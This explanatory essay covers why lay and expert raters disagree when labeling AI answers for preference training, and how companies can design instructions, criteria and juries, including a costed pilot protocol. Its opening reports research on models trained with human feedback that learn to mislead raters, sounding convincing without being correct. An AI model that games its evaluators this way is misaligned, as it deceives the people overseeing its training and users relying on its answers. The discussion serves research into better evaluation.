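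In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found serious problems. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model being trained was given only the opening of each story, which was too little to answer about 86–88% of the questions. Under these conditions, it could still learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to answer correctly.

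Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-style reward model, but gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Without the stories but with the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the test with human readers or retrain the programming model. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, but their results suggest that Wen and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary training does so. The results also show how much the source material matters, because a reward model trained on general preferences improved accuracy once it had the story to check against.

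## How far can better instructions close the gap?

Some of the disagreement between lay and expert raters may come from asking "Which answer is better?", which leaves each rater to decide what "better" means. A company can instead give raters detailed rules, examples and training, each of which affects a different part of the gap.

### A personal opinion or a shared rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instructions. Descriptive instructions ask raters for their own view, so the labels work like survey responses. Prescriptive instructions set out one standard and ask raters to apply it whether or not they share it. A researcher who studies what different people find hateful needs the first kind, and a social media company that enforces a content policy needs the second. Many datasets fall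 in between, and asking "Which answer is better?" with a page of loose advice probably does too. When two raters disagree under such mixed instructions, whoever collects the labels can't tell whether the raters hold different opinions or one of them misapplied a rule.

Sixty crowd raters, in three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Three earlier raters had split two to one on every post, so disagreement was likely.

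| Question | Guidance | Agreement between two raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. The short definition made no clear difference to agreement. Agreement rose only in the group with detailed guidelines, whose instructions also told raters to set their personal feelings aside.

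Pairs of raters with detailed guidelines disagreed 6.3% of the time, compared with 26.1% for pairs giving their own opinion. If both groups were equally careful, slips explain at most about a quarter of the disagreement in the opinion group. Noise could explain a larger share, because someone with mixed feelings about a post may waver more than someone applying a rule.

High agreement doesn't show that the rules are right. If a company told everyone to prefer the shorter answer, almost all doctors and lay raters would pick answer A in the cough example, and kappa would be close to 1. But a chatbot trained on those labels would learn to give bad advice.

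The Twitter posts illustrate the same problem. A majority of the earlier raters had called exactly half of them hateful. The published agreement figures imply that raters with detailed guidelines put about 17% of their labels in one category and 83% in the other, so at least a third of their labels must contradict the earlier majority. Kappa can't show which set of labels is better. People have to judge that by reading and debating the guidelines, which they can at least do when the standard is in writing.

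### Six changes to the rating task

A company that wants raters to apply one standard has several options besides longer rules. The table applies six of them to the cough example.

| Change | In the cough example | What it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Written definitions | "Accuracy counts more than friendliness" | Differences in weights and in how raters understand the question |
| Worked examples | A pair of answers about earache, with the preferred one explained | Differences in how raters understand the question or use the scale |
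| Practice with feedback | The rater picks A in a practice round and learns why doctors chose B | Differences in weights, and poor checking ability for errors that recur |
| Scoring by property | Separate marks for accuracy and clarity | Overlooked properties, and differences in weights if the company combines the marks |
| Access to sources | A reliable medical page on coughs | Poor checking ability |
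| More time | Ten minutes instead of two | Noise, and poor checking ability if the rater has something to consult |

If raters score each property separately, the company can set the weights without asking raters to change their priorities. One lay rater in the earlier example knew that answer A was inaccurate and still preferred it. With the doctor's weights applied to this rater's scores, B scores higher. The lay rater who couldn't check the answers already used the doctor's weights, so this rater needs a source to check them against.

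In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on preparing training data for reward models, researchers relabeled pairs that people had already verified. People working without AI help to check facts or supply subject knowledge matched the original labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. When people worked with a language model, the figures were 87% and 77%. We'd expect the larger gain on objective pairs if the AI mainly helped people check facts. But the combined method would also have an advantage if the original labels came from a similar process.

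Definitions can help experts too. In *A CAT with caveats*, 16 professional graphic designers rated the creativity of 60 artworks. The researchers randomly chose some of them and told them to disregard technical execution. These designers agreed with one another more than the rest did, probably because the instruction settled whether a polished picture counts as more creative, and the others differed over that. Such an instruction may not work when raters have strong professional convictions, as with the psychiatrists who disagreed despite a shared rubric.

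### Practice, feedback and examples

Researchers who study job appraisal have tested rater training for decades. The most established method is frame-of-reference training. A trainer defines each quality that raters will judge, such as decisiveness, and describes what good and poor performance look like. The trainees then rate a practice case, often on video, and the trainer gives the target score and explains it.

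*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of many studies and found that this training makes ratings more accurate. One of the measures that improved most was differential accuracy, roughly whether raters put people in the right order on each quality. This is encouraging for preference labels, which also depend on order. In this research, though, "accurate" usually means close to scores that experts agreed on, so the training brings novices closer to those experts even if the experts are wrong.

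In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) tested the parts of the training separately. Practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback increased the benefit. Explaining the standards made raters agree more with one another but didn't make them more accurate than a control group. A company that only sends its raters a longer document may likewise get more agreement without better judgments.

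Training raters doesn't always work. In Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, a randomized trial of 47 surgeons assessing trainees' suturing and knot tying, frame-of-reference training had no significant effect. The surgeons may have had little to learn because they already knew what a good knot looks like, and a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit.

Examples may help even without a full course. Dollinger and Shafran (2005), in *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research*, had five artists and five psychologists rate the creativity of drawings by 200 students. The psychologists first looked at 16 drawings from an earlier study, chosen to show the range. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.91.

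In Amabile's collage study, psychologists' and artists' ratings had correlated at only 0.44. The comparison suggests the examples helped, but the collage study used a different task and only 22 collages. A better test would compare psychologists who had seen the examples with psychologists who hadn't. Dollinger and Shafran recommend their method for research that reuses the same task with similar participants. AI companies rarely work under those conditions, because users ask about many subjects, and 16 examples about coughs won't help a rater judge an answer about tax.

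Pacific Standard's *Can You Learn to Judge Creativity?* describes an experiment that added feedback. Amateurs took a short lesson on the components of creativity, rated children's paintings, and then learned the scores that an expert panel had given. The researchers concluded that amateurs can learn to judge better. The amateurs may have begun to notice things they had missed, or they may only have learned to predict what the panel liked. Either would suit a company that wants cheaper expert-like labels. But a company that wants to know what ordinary readers prefer shouldn't train its raters this way, because the training may change the preferences it wants to measure.

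### One answer at a time or two

Companies can also change the form of the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, recruited 33 computer science graduate students to rate 720 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's public dataset. After an hour of training, the students scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same answers in pairs. Two students rated each pair. The researchers deliberately didn't define "quality".

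The table converts the single scores into preferences, so differences in leniency cancel out. The last column compares each student's verdicts in the two formats.

| | Two people, single scores | Two people, direct comparison | Same person, both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, including ties | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 19% | 12% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

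Neither format produced clearly better agreement, although developers often assume that comparisons are more reliable. More surprisingly, students contradicted their own choice of winner 12% of the time (last column), almost as often as they contradicted someone else's.

Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats measure different things. Noise could also explain much of the result, and the study can't separate these explanations because nobody repeated the same format. Saravanan and colleagues propose subtracting the 12% from the rates for different people, which leaves only two to seven percentage points for lasting differences between students. The students all came from one graduate course, so the lasting difference between lay raters and doctors could be much larger.

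The researchers also found that the pairs with the widest disagreements mostly differed between the two formats. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the answers. But with only two raters per pair, many of the wide disagreements would fall on different pairs through noise alone.

Finally, they replaced the students with language models of up to eight billion parameters. The models agreed with one another more than people did, but when they disagreed, it was rarely about the pairs that people disagreed on. Switching to models like these would make labels look more consistent without settling the cases that people found hard.

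### Nine experts describe their criteria

AI companies now pay professionals to write rubrics, on the assumption that experts can put their standards into words. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an expert's stated criteria help a model reproduce that expert's scores.

In *Overview of PBIG Shared Task at AgentScen 2025*, Hirota, Ohkuma and colleagues (2025) describe how experts rated business proposals that AI systems generated from patents. The experts first compared proposals in pairs, but they agreed so little that the organizers switched to numerical scores. Written guidelines gave examples for many of the scores. For specificity, "a platform contributing to carbon neutrality" would get a 2, and a washing machine that obeys voice commands would get a 4. Even so, Krippendorff's alpha for specificity ranged from −0.16 to 0.19 across three technical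 fields. Alpha for other properties ranged from −0.8 to 1, which suggests that some of the figures come from very few proposals.

Lin and colleagues worked with nine of these experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry. After scoring the proposals, the experts filled in a questionnaire about their professional background, how they scored each of six properties, and why they gave several examples the scores they did. The researchers then tried to make Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, score like each expert. They used model editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's internal parameters, based on a few of that expert's scored proposals and different parts of the questionnaire.

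The table shows how often the model gave exactly the same score as the expert, averaged over the nine experts. The last column compares each result with the version that used only the expert's background.

| Questionnaire information | Average match | Change from background only |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 16.1% | – |
| Background | 29.4% | – |
| Background and criteria | 26.3% | Lower for 7 experts, higher for 1 |
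| Background, criteria and reasons | 24.3% | Lower for 7 experts, higher for 1 |

The model usually imitated experts less well when it was also given their own account of their standards. Lin and colleagues suggest that some expert judgment is tacit, based on experience that experts can't fully express. An investor might sense that a product won't sell but be unable to write a rule that identifies such products.

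They also suggest that the experts may have made up some of their reasons afterwards, since the questionnaire came after the scoring. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. If an expert's standard had changed, an honest description of the new standard could still mislead a model trained on the old scores. But noise would also produce these changes, and the reported percentages could come from as few as eight repeated scores.

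A third possibility is that the method was too weak. Before editing, the model matched the experts on only 1.2% of innovativeness scores, while random guessing on a scale of five or six levels would match about 17% to 20%, so the model was apparently using the wrong part of the scale. Most model editing research is about changing single facts, and an account of how someone judges business ideas is much harder to insert.

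The drops were also small. One expert's match fell by 2.3 points when the researchers added the criteria, which is equivalent to changing one score out of 43. Even if adding criteria had no effect, at least seven of the eight changes would go in the same direction about 7% of the time.

The reported results may also be partly due to luck. With background information alone, no single number of edits gave an average match above 25.4%, yet the main results for that version average 29.4%, so the researchers must have used different numbers of edits for different experts. If they picked the best number for each expert, the scores are too high, and the comparison with the other versions is fair only if they did the same for those.

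A test with larger models supports part of the tacit explanation. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with up to 235 billion parameters on the same kind of proposals. With only the shared rubric, the models' agreement with experts was near zero on many properties. Examples scored by other experts usually helped, and examples scored by the expert in question helped more, especially with larger models. So small model size can't be the whole reason that written rules fall short.

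Part of the benefit may come from learning how strict the expert is, which takes only a few scores. But the expert's own examples also did better than other experts' examples on a coarser measure of which proposals stood out, where strictness should matter less. On technical validity, they scored 0.71, compared with 0.59 for other experts' examples.

Hirota and colleagues didn't test the experts' personal criteria, so their results don't confirm that such criteria do harm. The drop that Lin and colleagues found could easily be a result of their method. There is better evidence that scored examples contain information missing from a rubric, so companies that pay experts to write rubrics should probably collect scored examples too. An experiment with people would be more relevant to lay raters. One group could read an expert's criteria, a second could study the same expert's scored examples,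 and a third could do both. All three groups would then try to predict the expert's scores on new proposals.

### Five minutes for an essay

Good instructions make little difference if raters have no time to follow them. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union of Google workers (AWU-CWA) and an advocacy group (TechEquity) surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Only 14% said their employer's standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. About half called their training moderately effective, and 36% called it ineffective.

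Most respondents (69%) had target times for their tasks, and more than half of these said the targets were often too short for accurate work. One former rater described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Another said they got no pay for time beyond the target. Workers under this pressure will make more slips and look up fewer facts. A company might then attribute the errors to carelessness or lack of expertise when the deadline caused them.

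Unclear standards cause a different problem. Raters who don't know why the company rejected their work may start guessing what the reviewer wants, so their labels reflect neither their own opinion nor a consistent rule. One rater with business expertise said a reviewer without it had marked their answer down. Instructions can also change mid-project. A fact-checker reported three or four revisions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work, but the survey didn't measure label quality. The organizers also recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, and some respondents moderated content or rated search results instead of chatbot answers.

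Some instructions widen the gap even when raters follow them. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialized AI answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. For a medical answer, those parts may be the tone and layout, and the label won't show that the rater didn't check the dose.

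## When should each group of raters have its own criteria?

Google's raters could have given useful labels for the parts of a medical answer they understood, if each label had recorded which parts they judged. Someone who can't check a dose can still report that an answer was hard to follow. Giving each group its own criteria means deliberately asking it to judge only what it can. But this costs more than pooling the labels, and it helps with only some kinds of disagreement.

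### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of the gap | Sign in the data | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Raters change their choice when they see the same pair again | More raters per pair, or more time | Separate criteria, which would treat random clicks as a point of view |
| Lay raters can't check something | They switch after seeing a correction | Reliable sources, or an expert for that property | More lay raters, who would repeat the mistake |
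| Different weights | They accept the correction and keep their choice | Separate criteria | More facts, which they already have |

A company should test for noise first, because repeat ratings are cheap and the other two tests are hard to interpret without them. Most gaps between lay and expert ratings will have more than one cause, so a company may need more than one remedy.

Sometimes lay and expert ratings would lead a company to the same decision. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists generally rated chatbots' answers above other therapists' answers, and ordinary participants showed a similar trend. Someone choosing between chatbots and therapists as sources of advice could therefore ask either group. This doesn't show that the groups agreed about individual answers, and neither does the finding that patients and rheumatologists both favored Gemini.

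### One medical answer, two forms

Suppose doctors judge the two cough answers only for accuracy and safety, and patients judge them only for clarity and usefulness. With the same marks as before, A scores four for accuracy and nine for clarity, and B scores nine for accuracy and five for clarity. A single label would have favored one answer along with its fault. With separate scores, the developer knows what is wrong with each answer and can train the chatbot to write B's facts in A's style.

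Some studies already give expert and lay raters different criteria. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated three chatbots' answers to 30 health questions from Reddit. The physicians judged properties such as medical accuracy, completeness and potential harm. The lay people judged how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated comprehensibility, trust and tone, while medical professionals rated clinical accuracy and style.

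Rewarding trust is risky because lay people in the study by Shekar and colleagues trusted inaccurate answers about as much as doctors' answers. Trust is more useful as a warning, since an answer that patients trust and doctors consider wrong is more dangerous than a wrong answer that nobody believes. Usefulness has a similar problem. A patient may find an answer useful only because they believe it, so patients should judge usefulness after seeing any corrections from the doctors.

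Having clinicians judge everything is simpler to organize, but they may not notice which sentences a patient will fail to follow. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counseling, three clinicians rated each answer for clarity and empathy as well as accuracy. A long form also tires raters. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) dropped clarity from its psychiatrists' form to avoid overloading them. It also let them answer "unsure", which seems wise because experts miss things too. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the expert found factual errors in 12 of the 70 answers written by physicians.

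### Designs that keep the groups apart

| Design | Input | Output | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels by property | Two answers, and a list of properties for each group | Separate marks for accuracy, clarity and so on | Labels from every group on every pair |
| Routing | A question, and a rule for choosing raters | A label from one suitable group | One group per question, plus some overlap to test the rule |
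| One reward model per group | An answer | One score for each group | Enough labels from each group to train a model |
| One model with stated criteria | Two answers and a written criterion | A choice that depends on the criterion | Pairs with labels under conflicting criteria |
| A chosen jury | An answer and a list of seats | A predicted verdict for that jury | Many labels, with each rater's identity and background |

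A company that uses labels by property has a group of raters rate each property, trains a model to predict the ratings for each one, and combines the predictions into an overall score. The method fails if the rating form leaves out something important, or if raters let their view of one property affect their rating of another, as when a clearly written answer also seems more accurate.

Routing starts by sorting requests, so that a question about a drug goes to pharmacists and a request for a birthday poem goes to lay raters. Many requests don't fit one group. For example, a user might ask for a kind message explaining a new heart medicine to their mother. Pharmacists could check its facts but would have no special insight into whether it is kind.

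A company can also collect ratings in stages. In the work of Hirota and colleagues, experts scoring business proposals first judged whether each proposal was specific enough to assess. Technical experts then scored feasibility and, if the proposal passed on feasibility, its novelty and competitive advantage. Business experts scored customer need and market size. Similarly, a company could send medical answers to patients only after doctors had approved them. This saves effort, but a model trained on the patients' ratings would have no data on how patients react to unsafe answers, so its scores for those answers would be unreliable.

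To use one reward model per group, the company trains each model on that group's labels and scores every new answer with all of them. Adding the scores can give a group less weight just because its labels are noisier. Suppose 90% of doctors prefer answer B and 90% of patients prefer answer A. By the Bradley–Terry formula, each group's model separates the answers by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so the two gaps cancel when the scores are added. If half the patients' clicks are random, only 70% of their labels favor A, and their gap shrinks to about 0.85. The total then clearly favors B, although nobody's preferences have changed. The company should therefore put the scores on a common scale and use repeat ratings to estimate how much noise has shrunk each group's gaps.

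Expert labels are also expensive, which tempts companies to replace the experts with a language model. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of LLM judges gave safety ratings close to those of licensed clinicians 79% of the time, but its average safety rating was almost a point lower. The LLM judges also valued unsolicited health education differently. A chatbot trained on such ratings might become more cautious than clinicians want.

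### Judges fitted to each expert

People in the same group can have very different standards, so a company could model each rater individually. In Hirota and colleagues' tests, LLM judges usually imitated an expert better after seeing that expert's own scores than after seeing other experts' scores. The table shows what share of each expert's top half of proposals the judge also put in its top half after seeing nine examples. Guessing would give about 50%.

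| Property | Other experts' examples | The same expert's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | 66% | 64% |
| Customer need | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 49% | 67% |

The expert's own examples helped most for technical validity and market size. But their average advantage over all six properties was only about four percentage points (62% versus 58%), and mixed examples did better for innovativeness. Experts agreed relatively well about innovativeness in two of the three fields (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 and 0.46). Where experts share a standard, mixing their scores may work better because it averages out the noise in each person's scores.

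A check with another model, GPT-5 mini, gave similar results. Using the expert's own examples raised alpha from 0.19 to 0.40 for customer need and from 0.05 to 0.26 for market size. On the other four properties, neither kind of judge reached an alpha above 0.24.

In one case, a judge picked up an expert's strictness. The expert gave an idea for customizing electronic medical records a 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The judge fitted to that expert also gave it a 2, while the judge given mixed examples gave it a 4. The two judges described the idea in much the same way but held it to different standards. The study had no lay raters, so it can't show whether a separate judge for each group would capture most of these differences.

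### One model told which criteria to apply

A company can train one model that takes the criterion as input along with the answers, instead of training several models. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, built such a model from about 10,800 votes on Arena, leaving out questions that called for technical accuracy. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o wrote criteria favoring one answer and criteria favoring the other, so each pair became two training examples with opposite labels.

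The table shows how often a model picked the answer that fitted the stated criteria, on topics the researchers had kept out of training.

| Model | Criteria that favored the voter's choice | Criteria that favored the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, instructions only | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions only | 95.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions only | 86.2% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 97.0% | 97.5% |

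Models that only received instructions drifted towards the answer the voter had liked. Jia and colleagues think these models had learned the crowd's average preference during earlier training. Training on opposing criteria removed the drift, so a company that only tells an LLM judge to "rate like a patient" will probably see more drift than one that trains the judge on opposing criteria.

The 97% was achieved under favorable conditions. GPT-4o wrote the criteria after seeing both answers, so the model only had to recognize which answer a description fitted. Real patients and doctors might state their criteria more vaguely, or misstate them. The best version also needed to read both answers together. A version that scored each answer separately, as ordinary reward models do, reached only 78.4% and 76.0%. A model told to prefer the medically accurate answer also has to identify which answer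 is accurate.

The choice of criterion can move a model from first to last in a ranking. When Jia and colleagues asked for depth and detail, DeepSeek-R1 came first of 12 models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last. When they asked for concise answers, the two swapped places.

### A chosen jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose judgment counts. The system learns to predict how each rater would label a new item, and the developer specifies the makeup of a jury of raters, such as four doctors and eight patients. The system draws 100 juries with that makeup, predicts every juror's label, averages the labels within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

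The researchers tested it on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4, and the raters had also described their backgrounds. A standard model's predictions of an individual's rating were off by 0.90 points on average. Giving the model the rater's gender, race, politics and similar traits reduced the error to 0.81, and giving it the individual rater's ID reduced the error to 0.61. So group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Part of the rest may come from how strict each rater is, which wouldn't affect a choice between two answers. Professional training might also predict medical ratings better than demographic traits predict toxicity ratings. Even so, "lay" and "expert" may be too coarse to describe what raters want.

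Sixteen online community moderators designed their own juries, which changed the verdict on 13.6% of comments. Verdicts changed more often on comments that raters disagreed about.

The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In the earlier example, 65% of lay raters and 10% of experts prefer a confident wrong answer to a plain right one. The wrong answer wins narrowly if three of the 12 jurors are experts, but loses if four are. A developer who saw this would know that the verdict depended on the choice of jurors. But a jury still averages the judgments of people who can check a claim with those of people who can't, so it suits disputes about values better than disputes about facts. It also needs many labels from each kind of juror, and few companies can collect labels from thousands of doctors.

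### A precedent from language testing

The designers of the Occupational English Test (OET) faced a similar problem. The test checks whether health professionals who trained abroad speak English well enough to work in countries such as Australia. Candidates act out two consultations with someone playing a patient, and language specialists score the recordings. For years the specialists used only general criteria, such as fluency and grammar. According to *Towards improved healthcare communication* (Elder, McNamara and colleagues, 2013), health professionals had no part in writing these criteria, and some people who passed still struggled to communicate in clinics.

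Pill (2016), in *Drawing on indigenous criteria for more authentic assessment*, looked for criteria that health professionals already used. Educators in medicine and nursing watched videos of trainees and commented on their strengths and weaknesses. Pill sorted these comments, and those in 46 written reports on trainee family doctors, into themes, so the educators didn't have to state their criteria in the abstract.

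Many of the themes couldn't go into the test. Australian law requires separate assessment of language and professional competence, and the language specialists weren't qualified to judge a diagnosis. Body language mattered to the educators, but the recordings were audio only. The remaining themes became two new criteria, which covered how well candidates engaged with the patient and how well they managed the exchange of information.

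In *Extending the scope of speaking assessment criteria in a specific-purpose language test* (O'Hagan, Pill and Zhang, 2016), seven of the test's assessors spent a day learning the new criteria from a checklist of 24 behaviors, then scored 300 recordings from 150 candidates. Scores on the new and old criteria correlated at 0.82, or 0.94 after correction for noise, so both sets of criteria ranked candidates in nearly the same order. Because the same assessors scored both, their general impression of each candidate may have made the two sets of scores more similar. In further tests, the researchers found a small but lasting difference, and they thought there was a stronger case for reporting the two sets separately.

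The health professionals also helped to set pass marks. Elder and colleagues estimated that these marks would slightly lower the pass rate in two of three professions but put more candidates in the top grade. New criteria can therefore affect candidates near the pass mark even when the ranking hardly changes.

A specialist in clinical communication later revised the checklist. Four of the revised behaviors, including showing empathy, had no clear match in the original, so Pill and Knoch (2014), in *Review of data collected for OET/ARC Linkage study*, went back to the educators' comments and found that empathy came up often. Scoring of clinical communication alongside language began in September 2018, according to Séguis in *Language assessment of health professionals*. In its current guide, OET lists five clinical communication criteria and tells candidates that the test doesn't assess medical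 knowledge. OET says candidates mostly need 5 out of 6 on each language criterion and 2 out of 3 on each clinical one for a grade B.

AI companies could copy this division of labor, in which professionals supply the criteria and trained non-professionals apply the ones they can judge, but they should be more careful about whom they leave out. Pill acknowledges that patients may have the most important views on these consultations, but studied only professionals. One of the five criteria is now "understanding and incorporating the patient's perspective", and it is based on what health professionals think that involves.

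### Who sets the weights?

Giving each group its own criteria postpones the decision of how to weight them. If accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, the doctors' and patients' marks give answer A an overall score of 9 − 5w and answer B a score of 5 + 4w. B wins if w is above 4/9 (about 0.44). More ratings won't show whether w should be 0.4 or 0.5.

The case for letting users decide is that they asked the question and are affected by the answer. They know whether they understood it, and an accurate answer helps them little if they stop reading halfway. A doctor knows how long coughs last but has no special authority on how much reassurance is worth. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, people shared their troubles, and crowd raters' judgments of the replies matched those people's own feelings better than communication experts' judgments did.

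Supporters of professional standards can answer that nobody can sensibly accept a risk they don't know about. Mistakes also harm people who never saw the answer, such as a child whose parent gives the wrong dose. Professions have rules for these cases and can hold members responsible for breaking them. For example, health boards, rather than candidates, set the grade required on the Occupational English Test (OET).

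Critics of separate criteria can object that if patients call an answer useful because they mistakenly believe that coughs last a week, recording their view separately only preserves the mistake. The best reply is to show patients the correction and count only the preferences they still hold afterward. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because professionals write the corrections, and patients sometimes have good reason to doubt them.

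Professionals may prefer answers that send people to professionals. A company can check for this by recording whether each answer tells the reader to ask a doctor, as a psychiatrist did in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*. If clinicians give such answers higher marks even on questions that don't need a doctor, the company should discount those marks. But advice to see a doctor can be right even when it serves doctors' interests, as it is for someone with a cough and chest pain. Professionals who insist on a warning should therefore give evidence that it prevents harm, which patients and outside experts can examine.

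One compromise is to let professionals veto unsafe or inaccurate answers and let users choose among the rest. If an answer must score at least six for accuracy, answer A fails whatever the weights are. This works well for clear factual errors but less well for warnings, because each warning makes an answer slightly safer and slightly harder to read. A high enough minimum safety score would give professionals control over style as well.

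In practice, the developer sets the minimum marks, the weights or the seats on the jury. Gordon and colleagues warn that a company could use a jury to avoid blame for decisions it made itself when it chose the jurors, so they recommend publishing the jury's composition. Publishing the weights and minimum marks would also let users and professionals see the trade-offs and challenge them.

### A protocol and its cost

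A company with 1,000 pairs of medical answers to label could run a pilot that tests for each cause of disagreement before deciding how to label the rest.

1. Choose 200 pairs at random and have three lay raters and three clinicians judge each one. Everyone picks the better answer, explains the choice in a sentence or two, and then compares the answers on accuracy, safety, clarity and usefulness, with "can't tell" as an option.
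2. Repeat 100 of these judgments in each group, with the same raters, at least 20 other pairs in between, and the answers in the opposite order.
3. Where clinicians found an error, show some lay raters a correction and others a harmless note, and ask them to choose again.
4. Store a code for each rater with every label, along with the rater's training and relevant experience. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, 37% of the 224 participants had a degree in a health-related field, so a company can't assume that "users" are lay raters.
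5. For the other 800 pairs, give each group a short form with only the properties it can judge.

If lay raters earn $20 an hour and clinicians earn $150, the rate platforms have advertised for some specialists, the full form costs about $3 per lay rater (9 minutes) and $30 per clinician (12 minutes). The short form costs about $1 per lay rater (3 minutes) and $15 per clinician (6 minutes).

| Stage | Lay raters | Clinicians |
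|---|---|---|
| 200 shared pairs, three raters per group, full form | $1,800 | $18,000 |
| 100 repeats per group, full form | $300 | $3,000 |
| 300 second choices after a correction or note | $300 | – |
| 800 other pairs, short form, three lay raters and one clinician | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| Total | $4,800 | $33,000 |

The whole project costs $37,800, excluding recruitment and analysis. Having three lay raters give only an overall choice on every pair would cost about $3,000, while having three clinicians complete the full form on every pair would cost $90,000. Clinicians account for 87% of the budget, so savings matter most there. Adding a second clinician to each of the 800 other pairs would cost another $12,000. Adding one only when the first is unsure would cost another $2,400 if that happened on a fifth of those pairs. Specialists in other fields may cost less. Gordon and colleagues paid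 content moderators $40 for a survey of 30 to 45 minutes, about $53 to $80 an hour.

The pilot accounts for $23,400 of the total. If it shows that lay raters judge accuracy as well as clinicians do, the company could leave clinicians out of the remaining pairs and save $12,000. It should be more cautious about doing so for questions about doses or emergencies, because if one pair in a hundred contains a dangerous error, 200 pairs will include only about two, too few to show whether lay raters would catch such errors.
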